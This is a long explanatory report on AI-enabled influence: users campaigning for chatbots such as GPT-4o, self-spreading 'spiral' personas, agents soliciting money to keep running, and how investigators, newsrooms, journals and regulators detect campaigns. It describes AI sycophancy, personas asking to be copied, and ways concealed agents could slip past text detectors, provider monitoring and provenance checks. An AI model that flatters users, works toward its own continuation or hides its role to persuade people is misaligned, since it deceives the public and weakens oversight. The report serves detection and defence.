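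The French novelist Loïc Hecht had a similar experience and drew a more careful conclusion. In *IA quelqu'un ?*, an essay for Revue21, Hecht (2026) says he feels close to Lemoine because he felt the same vertigo while talking to ChatGPT. He spent seven years on a novel, much of it alone, and ChatGPT became an editorial assistant that helped him tighten paragraphs and judge transitions. One long conversation then left him shaken, and he began to ask what kind of relationship people should have with such machines if there is something behind the screen. Like Dawkins, he had given the system his own unpublished writing and got close attention in return. Very few people will read a stranger's draft carefully at any hour, so giving this attention, without arguing for anything, may be the most persuasive thing a chatbot does for a writer.

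Advocates themselves also look for respected voices. On AI-Consciousness.Org, a site that argues for AI sentience, Osmar (2026) writes in *I Believe They're Already Conscious* that people who would normally ridicule the idea tend to listen when Geoffrey Hinton supports it. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The site also has sections called "AI Voices" and "Please Tell Humans", so a visitor who comes for Hinton's opinion is one click from material presented as coming from AIs. A human editor put both on the same site, and could do so without Hinton knowing.

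### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest campaign on behalf of an AI system had no famous leader. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Thousands of users objected, some saying they had lost a useful writing partner and others that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, despite petitions and a second wave of protest, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

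The users got OpenAI to keep the model available for about six more months. This is the clearest case so far of attachment to an AI system changing a decision about whether to keep running it. The users had influence because they were customers who might cancel and because they were willing to describe their grief in public. OpenAI could ignore them once there were few enough of them.

There is no good evidence that GPT-4o was trying to stay in service, but OpenAI had trained it to please users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This kind of training favours replies that people rate highly, and people often rate warm replies highly. A model trained this way could become very hard for people to give up without having any goal about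 its own future.

### Users who pass on a chatbot's messages

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, reports that users of GPT-4o in particular began posting their chatbots' long, mystical texts on Reddit and elsewhere from about April 2025. The chatbots had taken on personas that often talked about spirals, and users called themselves and their persona a "dyad", or pair. Some users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Others posted "spores", texts meant to restore a persona if the company changed or deleted it. Users also published manifestos and argued for AI rights.

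These people reached a small audience, mostly one another and whoever came across their forums. But unlike Lemoine and Dawkins, they published an AI's words more or less unedited and asked others to help it spread. Of all these cases, this one looks most like a system seeking spokespeople, because the texts include requests to copy them.

Copying can produce that appearance without any intention. If chatbots write thousands of different texts for thousands of users, and a few happen to include a request to pass them on, those few will spread. Anyone who later searches the forums will find mainly them, just as the chain letters people remember are the ones with instructions to send copies. Lopez also looked for cases that fitted the pattern, so her post can't show how common it is among the hundreds of millions of chatbot users. It does show that a persona can spread from one user to another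 through people who sincerely want to help it.

A similar process may be starting among agents that have to fund themselves. Neylon (2026) explains in the *Dublin InQuirer* article *AI agents tried to assign me reporting tasks* that iLands agents start with a certain number of tokens and need real money to continue. The agents tried to give her work and lectured her on ethics, but she still hopes they survive. If readers who share her sympathy start paying, agents that inspire sympathy will run longer than those that don't. After a few months, the surviving agents would be unusually good at inspiring it, even if no agent or developer had planned this.

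### Manipulated, or simply convinced?

On a suspicious reading, users' attachment gives AI systems a way to gain influence that most safeguards would miss. Nobody has to lie. The advocate knows that the system is an AI, knows which company made it, takes no money and believes what they are saying. Exposing the source achieves nothing because the advocate has already disclosed it. If a future system were trying to avoid being shut down, people like the GPT-4o campaigners would be more useful to it than a hired columnist.

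The opposite reading is that these people formed a view from experience and then argued for it, as citizens are entitled to do. People who keep animals also grow attached to them, and that attachment helps them notice things others miss. Calling every such advocate a victim of manipulation would discredit favourable testimony from anyone who has spent time with an AI system. It would also be reckless if the systems turned out to matter morally. According to Faisal, Shevlin puts the chance that existing models have some form of consciousness at roughly 20%, which is too high to dismiss.

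An advocate's belief that an AI has an inner life can be sincere and still be weak evidence. A model trained on human writing could probably produce moving talk about its inner life whether or not it had one. If so, a reader who starts at Shevlin's 20% should stay close to 20% on learning that another user has sensed someone behind the screen, because the user would have sensed the same thing either way. Thousands of such reports should add little more than one does, since the users have all been talking to a few similar models.

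Arguments that don't depend on the system's own words avoid this problem. Dawkins's question about what consciousness is for deserves an answer regardless of how he came to ask it, and findings about what goes on inside models deserve a response too. *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, Hughes and Eisikovits's interview with Shevlin, presents his view that no single test has ever settled questions about consciousness, even for animals, and that behavioural and mechanistic evidence builds up slowly. On that view, an agent's email is at most a very small piece of evidence, and an advocate who relies mainly on it has a weak case, though the conclusion might still be correct.

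Attachment alone does not show that a system sought an advocate. Stronger evidence would be that it treated people differently according to how useful they were, or steered conversations towards its own survival when users had not raised the subject. Lemoine's transcript can't show such steering because he raised the subject himself. Yue's agent comes closer to seeking an advocate because it chose its own recipients, but it wrote to three people about philosophy and asked for no help. The agent that wrote to Ord did ask for money to keep running. But if its platform requires agents to earn their running costs, the platform's designers gave it that aim, and its request doesn't imply a deeper one.

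Officials and companies can often respond to an advocate by looking at what the advocate wants done, without deciding who persuaded whom. Granting some requests on behalf of AI systems takes little control away from people. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, so that retiring a model no longer means destroying it. Keeping a model in service indefinitely, or ending inspections of it, would reduce people's ability to correct mistakes, so a request for either needs much stronger evidence, however sincere the advocate is.

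## Detecting a campaign whose public voices are real people

To find influence operations, investigators usually search for fake accounts, copied text, websites that share a server, and payments that lead back to a sponsor. But an expert whom an AI agent has persuaded has a real name and an old account, writes in their own words and takes no money. Investigators using the methods that exposed Peace Data and the Badani network might find nothing wrong with that expert's column, so they would have to look for whatever reached the expert beforehand.

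### How investigators describe and rank an operation

Many investigators use a framework from *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) by Camille François, then chief innovation officer of the network-analysis company Graphika. It distinguishes between manipulative actors, who knowingly run a campaign and hide their identity; deceptive behaviour, such as using bot accounts to make a few people look like many; and harmful content, the messages themselves. François observed that the American public worried mostly about actors, technology companies about behaviour and governments about content. Anyone can read the content, but platforms know far more than outside researchers about who is behind an account and how it behaves.

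When an expert has been persuaded, the actor, behaviour and content can all look innocent from outside. The expert doesn't know there is a campaign, so they aren't a manipulative actor in François's sense. The behaviour is one person publishing one column, and the content may be accurate. Only the email shows that anyone else was involved.

Investigators also need to rank operations, but they can seldom measure whether one changed anyone's mind. Ben Nimmo, who led the Peace Data analysis and later joined OpenAI, proposed ranking them by how far their material spreads. His paper *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories, which OpenAI and Anthropic now use in reports on customers they have banned.

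| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", a cluster of accounts that OpenAI banned |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts |
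| Four | Mainstream media | Articles by seven invented journalists, run from Iran |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people | The Social Research Center, run from Russia |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action, or a call for violence | The KGB's AIDS campaign, if it influenced South African policy |

The Russian case in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* shows how the scoring works. The operators said they emailed schools in Lima in May 2026, posing as the local education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, which is enough for Category Four. Some stories included a reaction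 from a Polish member of the European Parliament, which fits Category Five, the rating OpenAI gave. If the schools had held the events, the case for Category Six would have been strong.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. Scorers must judge whether a denial counts as a policy response, so two careful people could score the same operation differently. The operators' internal reports also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so a scorer who believed those reports would rate the operation too high.

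The scale works less well for campaigns that aim to persuade only a few people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that try to go viral but misses those that don't need wide exposure. If an AI agent privately persuaded one official to change a rule, the operation would go from no category straight to Category Six, so the scale would register it only after it had succeeded.

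### Real accounts with somebody else's words

Cyborg propaganda, in which a campaign app supplies real supporters with AI-written posts, falls between a bot network and a persuaded expert. Kunst and colleagues classify campaigns by whether the identities are real and where the words come from. Bot networks publish automated posts under fake identities. In troll farms, people write the posts but publish them under invented personas. Grassroots campaigners are real people who write for themselves. Cyborg propaganda combines real people with centrally generated words.

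Kunst and colleagues argue that accounts whose real owners approve posts supplied by a campaign are neither bots nor clearly authentic. A platform that checks the account holder will find a real citizen who approved every post. But that citizen did not write the posts and may know little about the organiser who supplied them. Kunst and colleagues would find the arrangement more defensible if participants could see who funds and directs the campaign and could substantially change what they post, but they think the commercial systems they examined fail on both points.

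Platforms can't assume an account is deceptive just because it mixes human and automated behaviour. Kunst and colleagues cite an analysis of 3.1 million Twitter users, which found that accounts switching between the two usually belonged to genuine activists and public figures. A rule against such accounts would therefore catch many honest people.

Companies already sell this kind of coordination. One product, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each user and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Another, Greenfly, offers to "synchronize an army of advocates". Kunst and colleagues treat such advertising as evidence of what companies say they can do. This is sensible because the advertising doesn't show how many supporters take part or whether they persuade anyone.

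The persuaded expert is even harder to classify than the supporter with an app. The expert writes the column under a real identity, which puts it in the same part of the grid as grassroots campaigning. The only thing missing is a disclosure that an AI agent suggested the argument.

### Which signals survive

When a campaign's public voices are real people, the signs of fake accounts are the first to disappear. Investigators look for AI-generated profile photos, thin posting histories and groups of accounts created at about the same time. The French agency's network had more than 250 commenting accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A professor who has posted about toxicology since 2012 shows none of these signs. The account the agent used to write to the professor may show all of them, but only the professor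 and the email provider can see it.

Investigators also lose matching wording as a signal if the expert really writes the piece. Language models had already weakened this signal by rewording each message, and an expert removes what remains, including the foreign idioms. For example, OpenAI's investigators found an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition" on the International Burke Institute's website. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. A German or English writer would hardly have used the word, and a specialist on German politics would have replaced it.

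A shared mistake could remain after experts rewrite the agent's material. If an agent gives three specialists the same wrong figure and none of them checks it, all three columns will contain an error that independent research would seldom produce. Investigators could also look for the same obscure source or misdated event. This works only when the agent makes mistakes. If its claims were accurate, the experts would share only an argument they might have reached separately.

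Timing is better evidence of coordination among people using a campaign app than among experts. Anthropic's investigators noticed the French network when its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Kunst and colleagues expect posting times to reveal cyborg propaganda as well, because thousands of supporters receive the same prompt at once. But an expert's column appears when an editor has space for it, and two specialists who write about a bill in the same week may simply have noticed that the vote was coming.

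Network patterns have a similar weakness. Simulated agents were detectable because they constantly re-shared one another's posts, but experts who have never heard of each other have no reason to do that.

The French agency's sites were connected by a single deployment and by domains registered within ten weeks. Investigators can't learn anything about a campaign from the server that hosts an expert's column, because it belongs to the newspaper. The domains and mail servers behind the emails to experts would be more useful. If a "journalist" who wrote to one expert and a "researcher" who wrote to another used the same server, that would be good evidence of a common sender, but someone would first have to collect both emails.

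Any payment leaves evidence. Kunst and colleagues point out that companies selling campaign apps are easier to find than a covert botnet because they take money from clients and depend on app stores. An expert persuaded by an AI agent receives no money, so the only payment left to trace is the bill for running the agent. That bill might lead to the person who set the agent up, but it would not show whom the agent had persuaded.

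### What text detectors can and cannot catch

Programs that detect AI-written text have improved a great deal. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, after it caught only 26% of AI-written text in testing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago tested Pangram, the detector later used on Acutus's articles. It made almost no errors of either kind on medium-length and long passages, and it still performed well on text altered by a tool designed to disguise AI writing.

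Editing can still defeat a detector. In 2023 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues used a program to paraphrase AI text, and the share that one leading detector caught fell from 70.3% to 4.6%, with false alarms held at 1%. Newer detectors do much better against automatic paraphrasing. But if an expert rewrites an agent's argument in their own words, a detector is correct to label the text human, because it tests who produced the words.

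Watermarks have the same limit. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model adds to its word choices so that a program can recognise the output later. Kunst and colleagues note that small changes in phrasing can break the pattern, and that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a watermark.

A newsroom could still test the emails it receives, before anybody has rewritten them. How far it could trust a flag depends on how common concealed agents are among the senders. Suppose a newsroom gets 1,000 pitches, and its detector catches 90% of those from concealed agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 5% of the pitches come from concealed agents, the detector catches 45 of the 50. It also flags about 9.5 of the other 950, so about 83% of its flags are correct.

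If only 0.1% of pitches come from concealed agents, the 1,000 include one such pitch. The detector has a 90% chance of catching it and wrongly flags about 10 honest pitches, so only about 8% of its flags are right. For even half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 honest pitches.

Detection is probably harder in real conditions, because agents may edit their pitches until they pass and many honest people now write their pitches with AI. Even a perfect detector will flag those honest pitches, since the presence of AI text doesn't show whether anyone is concealing their role.

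| Assumptions for 1,000 pitches | Concealed agents flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% from concealed agents | 45 of 50 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 0.1% from concealed agents | 0.9 of 1 | 10 | 8% |
| 5%, and editing cuts the catch rate to 30% | 15 of 50 | 9.5 | 61% |
| 5%, and 30% of the other senders write with AI | 45 of 50 | 263 | 15% |

The last two rows use invented figures, but the last is probably closest to a modern inbox. In that row, a newsroom that rejected every flagged pitch would turn away nearly six honest people for each concealed agent, so a flag is at most a reason to ask the sender another question.

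### Signed files

Content provenance starts from the other end, by giving genuine files a record of where they came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program that supports it does roughly the following:

1. It records statements about the file, such as which device made it, when, and what edits followed.
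2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private cryptographic key.
4. A reader's software checks the signature against the signer's public certificate and recomputes the hash.

If both checks succeed, the reader knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The statements could still be false, because the standard certifies only who made them. A missing record proves little, since many websites remove such data when users upload a picture, and screenshots don't preserve it.

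C2PA could help against forgeries. If Lima's education authority signed all its notices, a school that received an unsigned one would have a reason to phone the authority. C2PA does much less about borrowed legitimacy. Suppose a professor reads an agent's email, closes it and types a column. The signed file would correctly record that the professor wrote the column on a particular laptop one afternoon, but it would contain no trace of the email, because no part of the email's file went into the column. Readers might even trust the argument more because the file has a valid signature.

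### What AI providers can see

The company that runs the model can see a campaign while somebody is still preparing it. Anthropic's investigators found the French agency's network after it had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but before it had built a real audience. They also found that somebody had used Claude to ghost-write testimony for a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, where people in the room would have heard only the speaker.

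The Social Research Center shows how an AI provider's view of its users' activity can help detect a campaign whose public voices are real people. The centre hired people in Latin America to do research, apparently without telling them that Russians ran it. Antoniuk reports that much of what it published was the researchers' own original work, done in good faith. A text detector would not have flagged that work, and a check on the researchers' identities would have found nothing wrong. But the operators also used ChatGPT to write reports about the centre to a superior, and OpenAI's investigators could see those reports.

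Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains how those posts led investigators to the rest of the campaign. Of 36 articles investigators sampled from the institute's website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Fortune (2026) found that one listed author did not know the site was using her name, and that others had died before the institute existed. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine what connected them to the operators. Even with the operators' prompts, investigators may be unable to tell whether an intermediary knows about the campaign.

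OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a tactic closer to recruiting a spokesperson. Operators created fake personas, some posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the country. The influencer's followers would have seen a real person expressing sincere opinions and getting support. Only somebody with access to the operators' accounts could see that the encouragement was organised.

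Providers can also see when agents or their operators approach officials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to draft emails to state-level US officials and policy analysts, posing mostly as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy.

### What AI providers miss

A provider has to find a campaign's account among a very large number of ordinary ones. Asking a model to translate a letter or polish an email is usually harmless, so OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) recommends looking at patterns of behaviour instead of single requests. A campaign to persuade experts would involve reading someone's work, writing to them, and adjusting the next message to their reply. Publicists, charities and doctoral students do this every day, so the provider has the same base-rate problem as a newsroom checking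 its inbox, on a far larger scale. Investigating each flag could also mean reading private correspondence.

AI providers don't always detect these campaigns themselves. In one case Anthropic investigated, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station. Most of it looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic already had the records, but its investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group.

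Account monitoring is also designed to find suspicious customers. The Russian and Iranian operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location, and wrote prompts in Russian or Persian. But an agent pursuing an aim that nobody gave it could be working in the account of an ordinary customer who pays by card and has broken no rules. The evidence would then be in the agent's searches for recipients, its drafts and any notes it kept between sessions, which a provider would not examine if it only checked whether the customer was hostile.

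Users can also move to another model. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI also learned from the reports that the wider programme involved at least hundreds of staff and ran AI models on the programme's own machines. If the user had edited the reports with one of those models, OpenAI might never have learned any of this.

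The largest gap in provider monitoring is open-weight models that people run privately, because the maker has no account to ban and no log to search. A capable principal with something to hide has a strong reason to use one. The published threat reports therefore probably overrepresent operators who were careless or who wanted a commercial model's extra ability. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable, so nobody can use them to estimate how common such campaigns are.

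### Email logs and shared inboxes

An agent's email log is the most direct evidence of whether several experts reached the same view independently. It would show how many people received the argument, how the agent changed it for each one, and perhaps whether a person approved the list of recipients. AI Village publishes its agents' logs, but most operators don't, and an operator who is also the hidden principal has no reason to. Email providers have copies of the messages they handle, but they mostly look for spam and fraud, and a few dozen polite, individually written messages don't look like either.

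Recipients also have copies of the agent's messages, whatever model it ran on. Nathan Calvin forwarded one odd email, which led to the exposure of Acutus. The email gave a made-up reporter's name, and somebody could check it. An agent that discloses what it is and makes a sound argument gives recipients much less reason for suspicion, and its campaign would become visible only if at least two of them compared what they had received.

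Experts in a field could agree to put all unsolicited approaches from AI agents, or suspected agents, into a shared archive. Suppose 20% of them join, and an agent picks its recipients without knowing who the members are. If it writes to ten experts, there is a 62% chance that at least two are members, compared with 26% if it writes to five. If half the field joins, the chance for ten recipients rises to 99%.

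Members might not connect two emails from the same agent, even if both were in the archive. A search for matching sentences would fail if the agent had rewritten each message, so members would need to compare what the emails asked for, which sources they cited and which servers had sent them. Members would also have to submit the emails they found convincing, which they have the least reason to report. If an agent passed for a doctoral student, its emails would never enter the archive.

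## Checks made by newsrooms, journals and public offices

Reporters, journal editors and officials can stop an AI agent's message without knowing that a campaign exists, by refusing to pass on anything they haven't checked. Their institutions already have routines for checking the sender, such as asking for a phone call, an identity document or past work, and for checking the claim, such as calling the person quoted or going back to the data. Most of these routines date from a time when every sender was human, and some would work much better than others against an AI agent.

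### Editors who caught false pitches

In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, a London editor describes a pitch from a freelance writer called Joseph Wales about fried chicken shops that spied on one another. Wales claimed to be sitting in the Stratford branch of a chicken chain, but the chain has no branch there. The pitch also looked like a chatbot's work, with numbered headers, bullet points and bold type. Wales stopped replying when the editor asked for a call.

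Wales would have done better on checks on his identity. He was really Wilson Kaharua, a copywriter in Nairobi who had lost work to AI and had generated the pitch with the chatbot DeepSeek. After the editor sent him £20, he agreed to a video call and explained how he had kept up the false name. He had used a forged driving licence to open a PayPal account, and he paid $3.99 a month for an American phone number that forwarded calls to Kenya. When the editor wrote to a Chicago marketing agency that Wales had listed as an employer, its founder confirmed that Wales had worked there.

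Another editor, Jacob Furedi of Dispatch, caught a writer called Margaux Blanchard in a similar way. She had pitched him a story about forensic teams training in Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado, but the town does not exist. Blanchard had already published in Wired and Business Insider, so a search for her past work would have reassured an editor. Wired had become suspicious of how she asked to be paid, but only after it had published her.

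The case of Victoria Goldiee shows more clearly how contacting the people and publications named in a pitch can expose it as false. In autumn 2025 she offered a story on private health care to The Local, an online magazine in Toronto. She had bylines in *The Guardian* and several well-known American magazines, and she quoted interviews she said she had already done. The editors decided to commission her. Then one of them, Nicholas Hune-Brown, contacted a doctor quoted in the pitch, who had never heard of Goldiee. A Canadian magazine she claimed to write for denied it.

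Hune-Brown also arranged a call with Goldiee. She was cheerful and had a quick reply to everything. When he raised the doctor's denial, she said her personal assistant had done the interview. She hung up when he told her that a professor quoted in one of her published articles had also denied speaking to her. She would have passed a check for a human voice, but the call was useful because he could compare her answers with what other people had told him. An AI agent with synthetic speech could probably have handled the first part of the call just as well.

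Other editors had judged her quotations by whether they sounded right. The editor of a Scottish law journal told Hune-Brown that they had "raised no red flags" because they were what he would have expected those people to say. The professor agreed that hers was "the sort of thing I might say". Language models are very good at predicting what a given expert would say, so plausibility is now almost worthless as a check. Asking the expert works much better, though not perfectly. An architect quoted in another article found no trace of Goldiee in her inbox but could not be sure they had never spoken, and she was happy with the words anyway. Editors could not have checked Goldiee's essay in *The Guardian*, about discovering underground music in England, this way because it quoted nobody.

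These cases don't show how often such checks succeed, because editors write about the pitches they catch. Goldiee had published dozens of articles since 2022. As far as anyone can tell, she and Kaharua were people using AI, and an autonomous agent might make fewer mistakes. It would still have difficulty supporting a false claim about the outside world, such as a restaurant in Stratford that doesn't exist or an interview that the doctor doesn't remember.

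Reporters often ask for a second source, but an agent may have supplied both. If it emails a reporter and two specialists about the same bill, the reporter could phone the specialists and hear what seem to be two independent opinions. The reporter would do better to choose the second source without relying on the pitch, and to ask both sources how they first came across the argument.

### Services that vouch for experts

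Many reporters leave some of this checking to services such as Qwoted, which pass their questions to experts. Waugh reports that Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts who appeared not to exist, used AI to write their comments, or spoke on subjects outside their field. Qwoted uses Pangram to flag AI-written answers and asks people to verify their identity.

One of those it banned was James Allen of a company called Billpin, a finance expert who had appeared dozens of times in outlets such as CBS News and the *New York Post*. He had repeatedly submitted AI-generated comments and failed the verification process. *Business Insider* had featured him in July 2023, three years before Waugh's article, so reporters had relied on him for years before the ban became public. The hundreds of bans show that the checks catch some false experts, but nobody can say how well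 they work without knowing how many remain on the service.

Dan Simon, Qwoted's chief executive, describes several ways people get round the vetting. A real agency may represent an invented expert, or a real person who lacks the expertise they claim. Checking the agency would not expose either, and checking a passport would not expose the second. A better test would be to look up a professional qualification with the body that awards it. In Allen's case, America's Financial Educators Council had questioned the qualifications he claimed. But many of the people newspapers quote, from decluttering consultants to AI commentators, work in professions with no register.

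None of this vetting would reveal that an AI agent had persuaded a real expert, so the reporter would still have to ask what evidence supports the expert's opinion.

### A real source with invented quotations

On 13 February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article that attributed quotations to Scott Shambaugh that he had never said or written. The article covered an attack on Shambaugh by the AI agent MJ Rathbun, whose code he had rejected. Vetting the source would not have prevented the error, because Shambaugh was a real person with a public blog. According to The Shamblog, several reporters had talked to him, but Ars had not contacted him.

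Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, relays an explanation from Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the Ars Technica article. Edwards said he was working in bed with a fever and tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract passages from the source word for word. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and got a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot could not read his blog, which blocks AI agents, and had made up plausible quotations.

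Ars retracted the article within two days, and Edwards lost his job. The site already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled, and Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) says that the article broke it. But the rule did not require anyone to compare the quotations with Shambaugh's post, which would have taken a few minutes. CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) observes that news organisations have to decide on their own rules for AI. The Ars case suggests that those rules should include checking quotations against their sources.

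The false quotations at Ars came from software that a reporter was using for his own work, not from an agent that set out to mislead the outlet. Similar software is now common in newsrooms. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, reviewed 209 sources on AI and journalism and concluded that journalists increasingly defer to language models on editorial judgements. In their account, this happens without anyone deciding that it should, because people tend to over-trust automated output, especially when it copies the outlet's usual style and appears inside the tools they already use. If they are right, an AI agent's email might have to persuade only the model that summarises it for a reporter, and reporters could stop making a required check even though it remains in the rules.

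Public reaction also seems to have depended on whether people read the original record. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where somebody had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where people had read his account or the full exchange about the code. This is the impression of one person with a stake in the dispute, but it suggests that reporters who cover an agent's complaint should link to the whole exchange.

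### Drug-company messages under doctors' names

Medical journals faced the problem of hidden authors long before language models. The best-documented case concerns Prempro and Premarin, hormone treatments for menopause made by the drug company Wyeth. More than 14,000 people sued over breast cancer they developed while taking Prempro, and the lawsuits brought about 1,500 internal documents to light. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used them to describe how Wyeth and a contractor, DesignWrite, got the company's messages into journals under doctors' names:

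1. DesignWrite wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth.
2. It added Wyeth's comments and sent the approved version to the doctor who would appear as the author.
3. It put the doctor's comments, if there were any, into a third draft.
4. It helped to submit the article to a journal, and its writers drafted replies to the journal's reviewers.

Between 1997 and 2003, DesignWrite's work for Wyeth on these products included over 50 peer-reviewed publications. It charged $25,000 for a report of a clinical trial and, at first, $20,000 for a review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the doctors received money for being authors. A DesignWrite employee told one of them that "we become your postdocs". An AI agent could make researchers the same offer at almost no cost.

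Some of the doctors pushed back. One complained that her outline contained many factual errors, and she agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her numerous changes. Another tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author. But DesignWrite generally accepted revisions as long as they left the marketing message intact.

Peer review often failed to stop the claims in this case. One reviewer objected to a sentence saying there was no definitive causal link between oestrogen treatment and breast cancer. DesignWrite's writer replied that the interpretation was well documented. A reviewer could compare such a sentence only with other published articles, and Wyeth was paying for some of those too. Large randomised trials tested the claims much better. One in 1998 found that the hormones did not prevent heart problems in women who already had heart disease. Another in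 2002 found that they did not prevent heart disease in healthy women and increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke.

Wyeth spent $413,140.60 on a meeting, a journal supplement about hormones and breast health, and the supplement's accreditation as a course for doctors. The supplement, which went to 128,000 physicians, acknowledged a grant from Wyeth. But it also said that the opinions were those of the authors, and it did not mention DesignWrite, which had written the drafts.

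Fugh-Berman was a paid expert witness for the people suing Wyeth, though nobody paid her for her article. She reasonably judged that the articles almost certainly contributed to widespread use of the hormones, but she had no way to measure their effect. People also disagree about what counts as ghostwriting. A US appeals court described one article on breast cancer as ghostwritten, but the journal's publisher later investigated and concluded that it was not.

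### What authorship rules can catch

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under these, an author must contribute substantially to the work, help write or critically revise the article, approve the final version, and accept responsibility for it. Anyone else who helped with the writing should appear in the acknowledgements. The doctor who insisted on numerous changes could probably have met most of the conditions for authorship, so the clearer breach was leaving DesignWrite out of the acknowledgements.

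In January, ICMJE (2026) announced new guidance on sponsors' agreements with researchers, authors' access to data, and AI. Under the guidance, when academic and non-academic institutions work together, at least one academic author should have had access to the primary data and been able to take part in the analysis, and editors may ask which authors did so. This allows somebody outside the company to test the claim and find errors. The rule would have applied to the four reports that DesignWrite wrote on trials of low-dose Prempro. It would have done little about the review articles, which had no new data to check and could mislead by discussing only some studies.

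The new rules on AI mostly concern who takes responsibility. Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* explains that AI tools can't be authors because they can't answer for an article's accuracy. Authors must disclose their use of AI when they submit, according to Journal Metrics. Individual journals ask for different details. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Programming Journal asks which tools the authors used, for what tasks and in which parts of the paper. In USACH's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a Chilean journal also asks for a chatbot's version and model.

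Such rules depend on authors reporting themselves, and Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that authors will lose some trust if they do. The rules also concern tools that the author chose to use, and a researcher who gets an argument from an agent's email, thinks about it for a month and then writes a paper may not regard the agent as a tool. A journal could instead ask whether anyone outside the list of authors proposed the paper or supplied its argument, and whether that was a person or an AI, which would also have covered DesignWrite.

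Holding a human author responsible still has some value when an AI wrote the paper. A journal can't punish an AI agent, but it can retract a paper published under a professor's name, and that risk gives the professor a reason to check the argument before submitting it.

### Comments and letters to public offices

Public offices have a harder job, because they often want to know how many people hold a view as well as whether it is right. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, southern California's air regulator, faced this problem when CiviClick delivered more than 20,000 emails opposing its clean-heat rules. Its board's decisions normally attract only a handful of comments.

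Some of the emails themselves showed signs that something was wrong. Canary Media reports that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff had to contact 172 of the supposed senders to get five replies, three of which denied sending the emails.

Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing about their emails could be from about 15% to 95%. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points, staff would need about 96 replies, which would mean contacting about 3,300 people at the same reply rate. The estimate might still be biased, because people who are surprised to hear about an email sent to a regulator in their name may be more likely to reply.

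AI's role in the campaign is also uncertain. CiviClick sells AI tools for writing messages, but its chief executive denies using them in this case. He says the firm contacted more than half a million people in the region, so many of the emails may have come from residents who genuinely objected. It is also uncertain whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced it, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. But almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court.

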